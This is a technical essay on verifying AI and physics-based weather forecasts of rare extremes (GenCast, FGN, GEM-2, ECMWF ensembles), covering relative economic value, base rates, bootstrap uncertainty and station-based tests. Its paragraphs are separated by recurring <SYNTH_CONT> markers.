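That reply is correct about the number of events, because the rare-event formula does not include the base rate. If ENS had the same hit rate and the same number of false alarms per event on both sets of cyclones, a 23% difference in the number of cyclones would not change its REV.

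But normalisation does not make the events equally hard to predict. The additional cyclones in HRES-fc0 may include many borderline systems that narrowly meet the program's criteria in one analysis and narrowly miss them in the other. To illustrate the possible effect, suppose two analyses share 100 cyclones and the second has 23 more, all borderline. One set of warnings correctly predicts 60 of the shared cyclones and seven of the borderline ones, and includes 400 other warnings that are false in both analyses.

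| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 100 | 123 |
| Hits | 60 | 67 |
| False alarms | 407 | 400 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| False alarms per event | 4.07 | 3.25 |
| REV at C/L = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The same warnings have a 9% higher REV with the first analysis. This difference is nearly as large as GenCast's one-day advantage of 11%. The effect could reverse if the additional cyclones were easy to predict.

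Price and colleagues therefore repeated the test with HRES-fc0 as the truth for both systems. The gap narrowed, particularly at one day, but GenCast remained significantly better for low cost/loss ratios at three to five days. They point out that this version of the test puts GenCast at a disadvantage in two ways. GenCast predicts ERA5, so even a perfect forecast of ERA5 would contain errors when measured against HRES-fc0. The tracking program also needs earlier weather data to identify a storm, and joining ten days of HRES-fc0 to an ERA5-style forecast creates a break in the data.

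The original test may favour GenCast and the repeat favours ENS. The advantage at three to five days appears in both, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of analysis. The one-day advantage is less certain.

The *Nature* version adds a test that compares both systems on the same cyclones. Price and colleagues matched the tracks to named storms in an international archive and kept only the storms and lead times for which both systems had a track. Between one and four days ahead, the average of GenCast's tracks was about as accurate as the average track from an ENS forecast issued 12 hours later. This supports the ranking for storms that already exist, but the test does not cover false alarms or storms that have yet to form, both of which affect REV.

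The heat test has a milder form of the same problem. Each system's percentile comes from its own analysis, so the base rate over 2016–2022 is almost the same for both. But a cell's hottest value might occur in 2019 in one analysis and in 2020 in the other. ERA5 comes from a fixed 2016 version of ECMWF's model with a grid spacing of about 0.28°, while the operational analysis changes whenever ECMWF upgrades its model. If ERA5's temperatures are smoother, they may be easier to forecast, and normalisation would not remove that advantage.

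### Forecasts that start six hours apart

GenCast's forecasts started at 06 and 18 UTC, and those of ENS at 00 and 12 UTC, because ERA5 processes observations in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. Its state for 00 UTC therefore draws on observations from up to nine hours later, which no forecaster would have had at the time. Its state for 06 UTC draws on observations from at most three hours later.

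Price and colleagues chose 06 and 18 UTC to avoid giving GenCast this advantage. They would have preferred to use ENS forecasts started at the same hours, but the archive holds those only up to six days ahead, and they are not free to download. The ENS starting data drew on observations from three to five hours later, so if anything, ENS had slightly more information than GenCast.

Although the two systems had equal information, they were tested on different events. One-, five- and seven-day forecasts from 06 UTC are all for 06 UTC, so the systems were tested at different times of day in every city.

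| City | GenCast, local standard time | ENS, local standard time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 03:00 and 15:00 | 09:00 and 21:00 |
| São Paulo | 03:00 and 15:00 | 09:00 and 21:00 |
| Baghdad | 09:00 and 21:00 | 03:00 and 15:00 |
| Los Angeles | 10:00 and 22:00 | 04:00 and 16:00 |

This implies that the two REVs for heat sample afternoon extremes at different longitudes, although Price and colleagues do not discuss this inference. The percentile covers all four times of day, so on land most exceedances should come in the afternoon. GenCast's result would then depend more on East Asia, Australia, South America and eastern North America, and the ENS result more on eastern Europe, the Middle East, India and western North America. If heat is easier to predict in one group of regions, two equally good systems would have different REVs.

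The published results don't show which system this favours. The effect should be smaller over the sea, which makes up most of the global table, because air temperature there changes less between day and night. Price and colleagues argue that the start times should not matter for global averages. This is reasonable for a score that uses all temperatures, but less so for an event concentrated at one time of day.

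They did match the hours in another test, of wind power at 5,344 wind farms, because the farms are unevenly spread around the world and wind varies through the day. They compared both systems at 06 and 18 UTC and estimated the score of ENS by interpolating between its lead times. A check on 2018 data showed that interpolation made ENS look better than it was, by about 6% at 12 hours. Rare heat on land is also unevenly spread at any given hour, so matching the hours would have made the heat comparison more reliable too.

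### FGN and a shared analysis

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, removes both differences. It compares GenCast with a newer system, FGN (functional generative network). GenCast makes many passes through its network for each forecast step, while FGN makes one pass per six-hour step. FGN creates different members by using 32 random numbers to alter how the network works. Four separately trained networks supply 14 members each, for a total of 56.

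Alet and colleagues used 2023 as the test year and gave GenCast 56 members too. Both systems' forecasts started from HRES-fc0 at all four standard times of day and were scored against HRES-fc0. Google had trained this version of GenCast further on that dataset for operational use, so it did not have the disadvantage it had in the earlier cyclone retest.

FGN matched GenCast's REV for heat above the 99.99th percentile and exceeded it for wind at lead times of one, five and seven days. FGN also had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of error, in 99.9% of comparisons, by 6.5% on average. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible event threshold, so it mostly reflects ordinary weather. A system can therefore improve its CRPS in almost every comparison without becoming more valuable to someone who needs warnings of the rarest heat.

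FGN also had higher REV than GenCast for cyclone positions up to five days ahead, at almost every cost/loss ratio where either system beat climatology. The gain was largest for low ratios and longer lead times. Some of it may come from the tracking program, which makes fewer mistakes with FGN's six-hour steps than with GenCast's 12-hour ones. To check, Alet and colleagues tested a version of FGN with 12-hour steps. Its average tracks were less accurate than the six-hour version's but still better than GenCast's from two days onwards. This test measured position error, so it does not show how much of the gain in REV comes from the shorter steps.

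They also mention an experimental extension of FGN that predicts cyclones directly, without the tracking program. They describe it as substantially better at predicting tracks, intensities and sizes, but do not report the improvement as REV.

Alet and colleagues also compared the operational version of GenCast with ENS over the whole of 2023, using HRES-fc0 as the truth for both, and report that the earlier results carried over. This strengthens the evidence for GenCast's advantage, because it adds a second year to the original test and judges both systems against the same analysis. The comparison also includes some months of an improved ENS, which ECMWF moved to a finer 0.1° grid in mid-2023.

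### A different 99.99th percentile

The FGN and GenCast studies both use the 99.99th percentile to define heat events, but the resulting events are of different kinds. For the FGN study, Alet and colleagues calculated percentiles separately for each place, month and time of day, from ERA5 data for 1993–2016. Unusual warmth in any season can therefore count as an event, as it can under the thresholds of Wessel and colleagues. The GenCast study used all-year percentiles, so in places with cold winters its events are summer heat.

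The events are probably also more common than the percentile implies. Twenty-four years contain only about 730 values for a given month and time of day, so the 99.99th percentile is practically the highest of them. In a stable climate, a new value has about a 1 in 730 chance of exceeding that maximum. If the researchers took the percentile directly from these values, the base rate would be about 0.0014, or 14 times the nominal 0.0001. Warming since 1993–2016 would raise it further. The percentile comes from ERA5 and the outcomes from HRES-fc0, so the base rate would also be higher if HRES-fc0 tends to be warmer than ERA5.

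The comparison between FGN and GenCast is still fair because both systems are tested on the same events. But the REVs measure the value of forecasting monthly records or near-records, not a temperature that occurs once in seven years.

### GEM-2 and daily extremes

*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* describes GEM-2, a system from the forecasting company Salient. GEM-2 moves forward one day at a time and predicts each day's highest and lowest temperatures directly. Systems that predict temperature only at fixed hours can miss the real maximum if it falls between those hours.

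Salient's researchers compared the REV of GEM-2 with that of FGN and an ECMWF ensemble at lead times of 0, 7 and 14 days. They defined events by quantiles of daily maximum and minimum temperature, rain, wind, and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. GEM-2 did best for short-range temperature and, at most lead times, for daily maximum temperature. FGN was better at 7 and 14 days, especially for wind, rain and 500 hPa height. GEM-2 beat the ECMWF ensemble for most variables.

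GEM-2's lead over FGN in daily maximum temperature may come partly from how the two were compared. FGN does not produce daily maxima, so the researchers estimated them by adding a typical day's temperature range, from ERA5, to FGN's daily average. They acknowledge that this may understate how well such systems could predict extremes. An unusually sunny day, for example, can have a much larger range. The result still matters to a user who needs daily maxima and has only FGN's standard output, but it is weak evidence that FGN is worse at forecasting the heat itself.

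The ECMWF ensemble here is the extended-range ensemble, which runs to 46 days, whereas the GenCast study compared GenCast with the medium-range ENS. A system that outperforms one may not outperform the other.

Why all the systems had so little value below C/L = 0.01 for rain, wind and the pressure surface probably depends on how common the events were. Take an event with a base rate of 0.05 and a user with C/L = 0.005, who would always protect without a forecast. For this user,

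REV = (1 − F) − 10.5 × (1 − H).

Suppose the user goes unprotected only when none of 50 ensemble members predicts the event, and that this happens on 70% of the days without the event. If it also happens on 7% of the days with the event, REV is slightly below zero. To have positive value, the forecast must almost never give a false all-clear, which is difficult for a small or underdispersed ensemble.

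Salient uses face-value REV, which makes such failures more visible because a user cannot choose to always protect when the ensemble gives a probability of zero.

The weakness does not necessarily extend to much rarer events. At the 99.99th percentile, a user with C/L = 0.005 would never protect without a forecast, and each false alarm per event reduces REV by 0.005. REV is therefore close to the hit rate unless there are very many false alarms, and the lowest useful decision threshold could still have considerable value.

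### Comparing curves from different papers

Even two curves labelled "GenCast, heat above the 99.99th percentile" may not be comparable. The 2019 and 2023 curves differ in training data, ground truth, event threshold, start times and number of ensemble members, so a higher 2023 curve would not show that GenCast had improved.

| | GenCast and ENS | FGN and GenCast | GEM-2, FGN and extended-range ensemble |
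|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2019 | 2023 | July–October 2025 for AI systems |
| Truth | Each system's own analysis | HRES-fc0 for both | ERA5 for gridded scores |
| Event threshold | Local, all year, from 2016–2022 | Local, by month and time of day, from 1993–2016 | Quantiles of daily values |
| Decision threshold | Best one, chosen afterwards | Best one, chosen afterwards | Equal to C/L |

Within any one of these studies, readers can compare the curves for different systems at the same event threshold, lead time and cost/loss ratio, allowing for that test's particular problems. The FGN study is the cleanest of the three because both systems had the same starting data, truth and hours. In the GenCast study, the ranking for cyclones at three to five days is more reliable than the exact ratios. The GEM-2 study covers only four months and leaves out the whole northern winter.

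Only the ranking of the systems can be applied across studies, and only with care. FGN did at least as well as GenCast for the rarest heat and wind in 2023, and GenCast kept its advantage over ENS in the same year with the same truth, so a reasonable inference is that FGN would also beat ENS there. The size of that advantage cannot be estimated by multiplying the 2019 ratio of 1.9 by a ratio from the FGN study, because the two ratios refer to different events.

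GEM-2's results cannot extend this chain of comparisons because they are face-value REVs. To compare the systems directly, researchers would have to score the original forecasts with the same code, events, ground truth and rule for acting on a probability.

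## How much one test year can show at the 99.99th percentile

A comparison over one year depends on that year's extreme weather, even when the code, events and ground truth are the same. A global grid contains tens of thousands of exceedances of the 99.99th percentile, but they come from far fewer heatwaves. The percentile also depends on only a few values at each place.

### A threshold set by the hottest few values

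Price and colleagues used seven years of data for their heat thresholds. That gives 10,228 values per grid cell, so the 99.99th percentile depends on the two or three highest. The default interpolation in common software would put it just below the second-highest, so two values would exceed it. The base rate over those years would then be about 0.0002, and the "7-year high" would be exceeded about once every 3.5 years. This hardly affects REV at cost/loss ratios of 0.01 to 0.2, because the rare-event formula does not contain the base rate.

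The error at a single place can be much larger. If the values were independent and the climate stable, the true chance of exceeding the second-highest of 10,228 values would be between 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 2,200 at 90% of places. A temperature at the same percentile could therefore occur every 20 years in one city and every 18 months in another. Heatwaves widen this range, since a place's two highest values often come from the same few days. The errors partly cancel over the whole globe, so the average base rate is more reliable than any one city's.

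The test year, 2019, is also one of the seven years used to set the threshold. Suppose a cell's highest value in the other six years is 37.0°C, and a heatwave in 2019 brings values of 41.0, 40.5, 40.1 and 39.5°C. With a threshold from those six years alone, all four values would count as events. Including 2019 raises the threshold to just under 40.5°C, so only two of them count. An ensemble member that forecasts 40.1°C then no longer counts as predicting the event, even though its forecast is more than 3°C above anything in the other six years. Setting the threshold from years outside the test avoids this problem.

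Extending the record to 39 years, which contain about six exceedances of the true 99.99th percentile, lowers the typical error in the base rate from about 70% to about 40%. Statisticians can reduce the error further by fitting a curve, usually a generalised Pareto distribution, to all the values above some high level. That level must be high enough to exclude ordinary weather, which would bias the curve, but low enough to leave enough values to fit it.

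Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, examined this compromise with 10,560 years of simulated US weather from ACE2, an AI climate model trained on ERA5. They checked the fitted curves against direct counts of 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfalls. The curves matched the counts well when fitted to about the 500 highest daily values or fewer. Rain at least as heavy as the 500th value falls about once in 21 years, and no observed record contains hundreds of such days. A 7-year temperature is much easier to estimate, because a 40-year record includes several exceedances and the curve does not have to extend beyond them.

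Longer records, however, include an older and cooler climate. Suppose temperatures at some place are normally distributed and warming raises their average by a quarter of a standard deviation. Temperatures then exceed the old 90th percentile 1.5 times as often, the old 99th 1.9 times as often and the old 99.99th 2.6 times as often, so a 7-year high now comes about every 2.6 years. Tests that use older baselines have this problem, but GenCast's thresholds largely avoid it because they come from 2016–2022, which is centred on the test year.

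### Tens of thousands of exceedances in far fewer heatwaves

The GenCast test has 730 forecasts on a grid of 721 by 1,440 cells. At the nominal base rate, that gives about 76,000 exceedances at each lead time. If they were independent and the hit rate H were 0.6, its standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 76,000) ≈ 0.002.

With only 20 independent events, the standard error of the hit rate H would be 0.11, and the 95% range for H would run from about 0.39 to 0.81. For a system with four false alarms per event and a user with C/L = 0.05, that uncertainty alone would put REV anywhere from 0.17 to 0.60.

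The effective number of events lies somewhere between these figures. When a large, slow-moving area of hot air covers thousands of cells for a week, a forecast that gets its position and strength right scores hits in most of them. Over the sea, air temperature follows the slowly changing temperature of the water, so one warm patch can bring exceedances for weeks. If n exceedances fall into equal clusters of m, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, the effective number is

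n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

The table shows what this does to a hit rate of 0.6. The numbers of heatwaves are illustrative.

| 76,000 exceedances in | Correlation within a heatwave | Effective number | Standard error of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate events | – | 76,000 | 0.002 |
| 200 heatwaves | 0.3 | 660 | 0.02 |
| 200 heatwaves | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 20 heatwaves | 1 | 20 | 0.11 |

Real heatwaves vary greatly in size, which lowers the effective number further. If one heatwave accounts for half of all exceedances and a system catches or misses it as a whole, the effective number is below four, no matter how many small heatwaves make up the rest.

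Some published error bars do not account for this. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, calculated theirs from the number of records in individual grid cells (162,751 for heat in 2020), although they acknowledge that one extreme event can count many times in neighbouring cells. As a partial check, they kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month, which removes most of the repetition in time but none in space. The ranking of the systems did not change. Biegert and colleagues, in their study of how scores affect rankings for records, also assumed that scores at different places and times were independent, and they warn that allowing for dependence would probably widen their intervals.

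Comparing two systems on the same heatwaves takes less data than measuring either one accurately, because the same heatwaves tend to be easy or hard for both. But 20 heatwaves are still few. Suppose system A catches every heatwave that B catches and some that B misses. A would need at least six extra catches, a difference in hit rate of 0.3, to reach the usual 5% level in a sign test, which calculates how often tossing a fair coin would give such a one-sided result.

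### What a block bootstrap corrects

The block bootstrap in the GenCast test builds artificial years from runs of consecutive forecasts, which keeps most of each heatwave together. If 20 consecutive forecasts succeed or fail together, drawing them one at a time would make the standard error too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

Price and colleagues used a version of the block bootstrap with blocks of random length. They set the average length automatically from the data, separately for each lead time, event threshold and cost/loss ratio. They paired each GenCast forecast with the ENS forecast started six hours earlier and resampled the pairs. If GenCast's advantage came from one heatwave, some resampled years would include it several times and about a third would leave it out, so the confidence interval would be wide.

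The bootstrap can only resample what happened in 2019. If a year has 20 independent heatwaves and a system catches all of them, every artificial year will have a hit rate of 1, and the bootstrap interval will have no width. Yet a system with a true hit rate of 0.86 would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. If a weakness appears only in a kind of heatwave that occurs once every five years on average, 82% of test years would not reveal it, because they would contain no such heatwave.

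Resampling in blocks also breaks any correlation that lasts longer than a block. Dry soil can make a whole summer hotter, and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affects temperatures for many months. One year is a single sample of such conditions, however many times the bootstrap resamples its weeks. Price and colleagues say their test concerns the difference that would appear over infinitely many years in a stable climate, but data from 2019 alone cannot show how much that difference varies from year to year.

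Wessel and colleagues used five-day blocks for their test of heat records in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, had a Brier score for records 24% better than ENS's, with a 90% interval of 23–26%. Blocks of one or ten days led to the same conclusions. This is good evidence that WeatherNext 2 was better in 2022, but the narrow interval does not predict its advantage in another year. Wessel and colleagues say that the events of 2022 strongly affected their results for individual regions.

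### Choosing the decision threshold with hindsight

Potential REV uses the test events twice, first to find the best decision threshold and then to calculate the saving. If the test year has a single heatwave and seven of 50 members predicted it, the best threshold in hindsight is just below 14%, which catches the heatwave with as few false alarms as possible. Nobody could have known to choose that threshold before the heatwave.

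With more events, the advantage of hindsight shrinks but does not disappear, because the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be one that luck has raised. Suppose two decision thresholds both have a true REV of 0.40, and each estimate has a standard error σ. If the correlation between their errors is r, the higher estimate exceeds 0.40 on average by

σ√[(1 − r)/π].

The excess is about 0.03 when σ = 0.11 and r = 0.8, and negligible when σ = 0.002. A fifty-member ensemble offers many more than two thresholds, but neighbouring ones add little because they give nearly the same warnings. The bias should mostly cancel when two systems have ensembles of the same size, so it is a bigger problem for the height of an REV curve than for a ranking.

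The bootstrap does not remove this bias, because the best threshold for each artificial year is still selected using that year's outcomes. Repeating the selection each time does show how much it adds to the uncertainty.

A method used with single forecasts has the same problem. Biegert and colleagues compared AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, after converting each model's forecasts into probabilities using the outcomes from the test itself. They found that AI models were the most informative in most settings, and that the ranking changed little up to record-breaking thresholds. But if a cell has one record in the test and a model's highest forecast coincides with it, the conversion gives a probability of 100% then and 0% at all other times, which earns a perfect score. Because every model's forecasts are converted this way, the ranking is more reliable than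 the scores.

The solution is to choose decision thresholds, or calibrate the probabilities, on other years. Wessel and colleagues calibrated ENS in each grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to learn how to correct the ensemble's average and spread, then applied the correction to 2022. Three days ahead, the correction improved raw ENS's Brier score for records by 14%. Without any correction, the operational version of GenCast beat raw ENS by 21% and WeatherNext 2 by 24%. So poor calibration explains some of the AI systems' advantage over raw ENS, but probably not all of it.

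The correction also produced too many warnings of records. It used two years of earlier forecasts, which were enough to correct ordinary temperatures but not records. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as raw ENS predicted, but only 0.72 times as often as corrected ENS predicted. Potential REV would assume a better correction than the one ENS received.

### Scoring only the days with extremes

Even when extremes are so scarce, checking how well each system predicted only the extremes that happened can make a good forecast look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, where the manager asks whether the demand forecast was any good. On days chosen because demand was unusually high, even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low.

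*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. Each simulated outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. One forecaster issues μ, the best possible forecast. Another always issues the long-run average, 0. A third deliberately exaggerates by issuing μ + 2.5.

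| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| μ + 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The exaggerator is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Outcomes that high usually have a large unpredictable part. When the outcome is 2, μ averages only 0.67, so on average the best forecast is 1.33 too low and the exaggerated one is 1.17 too high. The effect shrinks when the weather is highly predictable, because chance then contributes less to the highest outcomes.

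REV avoids the problem because it includes the cost of false alarms. Suppose a user with C/L = 0.1 wants protection against the highest 5% of outcomes. Acting on the best forecaster's probabilities gives an REV of 0.30. Acting on the exaggerator's probabilities as stated means protecting on more than 99.9% of occasions, which gives an REV of −1.11. Potential REV is 0.30 for both forecasters, because adding 2.5 to every forecast does not change the forecasts' order. A well-calibrated forecaster therefore cannot gain by exaggerating under either version of REV.

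### Seven-year highs and records

A value above the 99.99th percentile may still be well within the range of a system's training data. GenCast was trained on 40 years of weather, and in a stable climate only about one 7-year high in six would exceed every value at that place in those 40 years. GenCast's advantage for 7-year highs is therefore weak evidence about its forecasts of heat that a place has never had before.

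Zhang and colleagues directly tested how well models forecast records, using single forecasts for 2018 and 2020. They defined a record as a value above the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell and calendar month, or below the minimum for cold. Over all temperatures in 2020, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, but HRES did better on heat, cold and wind records at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the highest value in the training data.

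Wessel and colleagues object that testing only on records favours HRES, because these AI models forecast the average of the possible outcomes while HRES describes one possible outcome. In the simulation, a random draw from the correct distribution has a mean squared error of about 2.79 on the highest 5% of outcomes, worse than the 2.12 for the average, which suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. HRES must therefore have had better information about the records or tended to forecast temperatures that were too high.

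There is some evidence that HRES tends to run warm. Wessel and colleagues found HRES above the ENS average for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member would be above it about half the time. In the 2022 data of Biegert and colleagues, HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, and its errors on those were also generally the smallest. The analysis used to judge HRES comes from the same physics-based model, so the two may share local features that the AI models smooth out.

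The published counts can also be used to calculate REV, which takes false alarms into account. The table shows REV for the heat records from Biegert and colleagues. It combines lead times of one to ten days and treats any forecast above the record as a warning.

| System | Hit rate | False alarms per event | REV at C/L = 0.05 | REV at C/L = 0.2 | REV at C/L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
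| GraphCast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Aurora | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

HRES has the highest REV for users with cost/loss ratios below about 0.23, a range that includes most of the ratios reported for severe weather. This advantage holds even when false alarms are counted, but it depends on users acting only when the forecast exceeds the record. Acting at a slightly lower forecast temperature could recover some of the value that the AI models lose.

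The ranking is different for ensembles. In the 2022 test by Wessel and colleagues, heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, so its probabilities showed no sign of a limit at the old maximum. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data. Some of the record temperatures may not have been new to WeatherNext 2, since its developers had trained it further on more recent analyses. The result also covers only heat, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind.

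The two main analyses often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 grid-cell records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with 317,268 in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat ENS when HRES-fc0 was the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, ENS had the better Brier score for records at 00 UTC, which is night-time over most land. After a statistical correction for the disagreement between the analyses, the AI ensembles beat ENS with either one as the truth. A bootstrap cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis, because every artificial year uses the same one.

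A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in the system's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study by Sun and colleagues of the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI system, predicted it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar weather in other regions during the training period. To test whether a system can predict a new kind of event, researchers would have to remove similar events in all regions from the training data and retrain the system.

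### More years, reforecasts and pooling

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test years. If a year brings 20 independent heatwaves worldwide and the hit rate is 0.6, the standard error is 0.11 for one year, about 0.05 for five years and 0.02 for 30. Additional years also bring different background conditions. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking in 2018, when the tropical Pacific was moving from La Niña (the cool counterpart of El Niño) towards El Niño, and in 2020, when it was moving the other way. Two years is a small sample, but their agreement is more informative than a narrower error bar for either year would be.

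One city cannot provide enough events. If its heatwaves above the 99.99th percentile come 20 years apart, collecting 20 of them takes 400 years. Researchers therefore have to combine data from several places, preferably far apart, because neighbouring grid cells usually record the same heatwave.

Reforecasts, which run today's system on past dates, can supply decades of test data and also help with calibration. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that Herman and Schumacher (2018) trained a statistical model on reforecasts and improved on raw ensemble forecasts of locally extreme rain across the contiguous United States. However, reforecasts for the 1980s start from fewer observations than current forecasts, so they may understate what a system can do now.

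AI systems pose a further difficulty because most past years are in their training data. Testing GenCast on 1995, for example, would partly measure memorization. Researchers could instead train several versions, each without a different group of years, and test each version on the years left out of its training. GenCast took about five days to train on 32 of Google's AI chips, so ten versions, each missing four of the 40 years, would take about 50 days on the same hardware. The forecasts would take longer. Each ensemble member takes eight minutes on one chip, so running 50 members twice a day for one test year would occupy that chip for about 200 days.

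Lower event thresholds provide more data from the same test year. A system's lead at the 99.99th percentile is more believable if it also leads at the 90th, 99th and 99.9th. Wessel and colleagues found such consistency for WeatherNext 2, whose Brier score was 23% better than that of ENS at the 90th percentile and 24% better for records. Lerch and colleagues give a statistical reason to keep ordinary weather in the comparison. In their simulations with about five expected observations in the tail, tests that concentrated on the tail were generally no better at identifying the correct forecast than a test using the ordinary logarithmic score. But relying on common weather assumes that a lead there carries over to rare weather, and FGN's broad lead over GenCast did not carry over to the rarest heat.

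Researchers can also recalculate both systems' REVs without the largest heatwave in the test. If the ranking reverses, the published result was mostly due to that heatwave.

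## Tests against station and radar measurements

Most of the REVs discussed so far use a gridded analysis as the truth. But a user's loss depends on the weather at one orchard, road or hospital, where the analysis may be wrong. Researchers can instead compare forecasts with measurements from thermometers, rain gauges or radar, although these also have errors.

### Errors that forecasts share with an analysis

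An analysis begins as a short forecast, which observations then correct. Where observations are scarce or carry little weight, the analysis keeps the model's errors. Suppose a model is always 2°C too cool in a certain valley on hot afternoons. If a thermometer there reaches 38°C while the forecast and the analysis both give 36°C, the forecast matches the analysis but is 2°C too low.

Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson (2014) warn in *Verification of extreme weather events*, a report for ECMWF, that testing a forecast against its own model's analysis is a particular problem for rain, wind and temperature near the ground. The model generates these values with the same formulas in the analysis as in the forecast, so the two can share errors. An AI system trained on a reanalysis can learn the same errors, so a test against that reanalysis can overstate its skill too.

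A grid value is also an average over a cell, which smooths out local extremes. At some Alpine stations, mostly on mountains, the 98th percentile of August wind was above 14 m/s, while ECMWF's model gave less than 4 m/s. In July, the 98th percentile of temperature was 10–12°C above the median at many stations in southern Scandinavia, but only 6–8°C above it in the model. An analysis on the same kind of grid leaves out the same local extremes, so a test against it does not penalise the forecast for missing them.

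### Two airfields in west London

Heathrow Airport and RAF Northolt share the same nearest point on the model's grid, so the model gives both the same climate, with a 90th percentile of 23.5°C for midday temperature in July. The observed 90th percentile at Heathrow is 26°C. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the model may be too cool, or that Heathrow's large airfield warms up more on sunny days than the rest of the grid cell.

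A forecaster could correct a constant difference by treating 23.5°C in the model as 26°C at Heathrow. But at an airfield that warms most on sunny days, the difference will vary from day to day, so some error will remain after any simple correction, even if the model predicts the cell average perfectly.

Northolt's record contains more extreme values than Heathrow's, both hot and cold, which is odd for two neighbouring airfields. Magnusson and colleagues suspect errors in the observations, but none of the values is unrealistic enough for a simple check to catch. Such errors matter more as the event becomes rarer. At the 99.99th percentile, one mistyped temperature in 10,000 would be as common as the event. If a fifth of the recorded events were typing errors, even a perfect forecast of the real weather would have a hit rate of only about 0.8.

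Comparing each observation with a short forecast would find more of these errors, and centres do this when they prepare an analysis. In a test of forecasts, however, this check could remove correct observations of extreme weather when the forecast was bad, so Magnusson and colleagues excluded only physically impossible values. Wind observations also contain rounding errors because stations report wind speed in whole numbers.

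### Economic value at European stations

Magnusson and colleagues used about 1,600 European stations for temperature and wind and 1,100 for daily rainfall. An event was a value above the station's 98th percentile for that calendar month or, for cold, below its 2nd. They calculated potential REV for forecasts one, four and seven days ahead, from July 2011 to June 2013, and weighted the stations to allow for their uneven spacing. These results come almost entirely from land, unlike the global tables in the GenCast test.

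Magnusson and colleagues compared HRES, the ensemble's control run and the full ensemble. The ensemble had more value than its control run for every variable and lead time, with the largest gain for rain and the smallest for temperature. This agrees with the tests against analyses. HRES, which had a finer grid, still had some value for temperature at high cost/loss ratios where the ensemble had none. The team suggests that a finer grid represents coastlines and station heights better, and that this advantage is easier to see against thermometers than against a smooth analysis.

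For rain, the coarser control run unexpectedly beat HRES at four and seven days. One speculative explanation is that fine detail lowers the score at these lead times, when a forecast is more likely to put a shower in the wrong place.

In a comparison of single rain forecasts from different centres, bias affected the REV curves. At lead times of one and four days, the UK Met Office had higher REV than ECMWF at low cost/loss ratios and lower REV at high ones. The Met Office predicted heavy rain too often, which suits users for whom protection costs little relative to the loss it prevents, while ECMWF predicted it too rarely. When each user applied their best decision threshold to each centre's ensemble, ECMWF had the highest REV at every cost/loss ratio and lead time.

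The decision thresholds may have lowered the ensemble curves for users with low C/L. Magnusson and colleagues give 10% to 90% in steps of 10% as an example of the thresholds they tried. With those thresholds, a user with C/L = 0.03 would act only when at least five of 50 members predicted the event, although acting on two would be better if the probabilities were reliable.

### A score that does not fade with rarity

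Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, point out that traditional scores tend towards trivial values, such as 0 or 1, as events become rarer. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also used Ferro and Stephenson's symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI). With H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate,

SEDI = [log F − log H − log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)] / [log F + log H + log(1 − F) + log(1 − H)].

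SEDI is 0 when the hit rate H equals the false alarm rate F, and it approaches 1 for a perfect forecast. Forecasters can raise it by overforecasting, so Magnusson and colleagues first adjusted the forecast's event threshold until there were as many warnings as events. The numbers of misses and false alarms are then equal, and b, the number of false alarms per event, is 1 − H. Because of this adjustment, SEDI measures potential skill, as potential REV does.

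Forecasts can lose value even when their SEDI stays steady. The table applies the SEDI and REV formulas to three hypothetical systems, each with as many warnings as events and a SEDI of 0.50.

| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarms per event | REV at C/L = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.233 | 0.767 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.906 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.955 | −0.01 |

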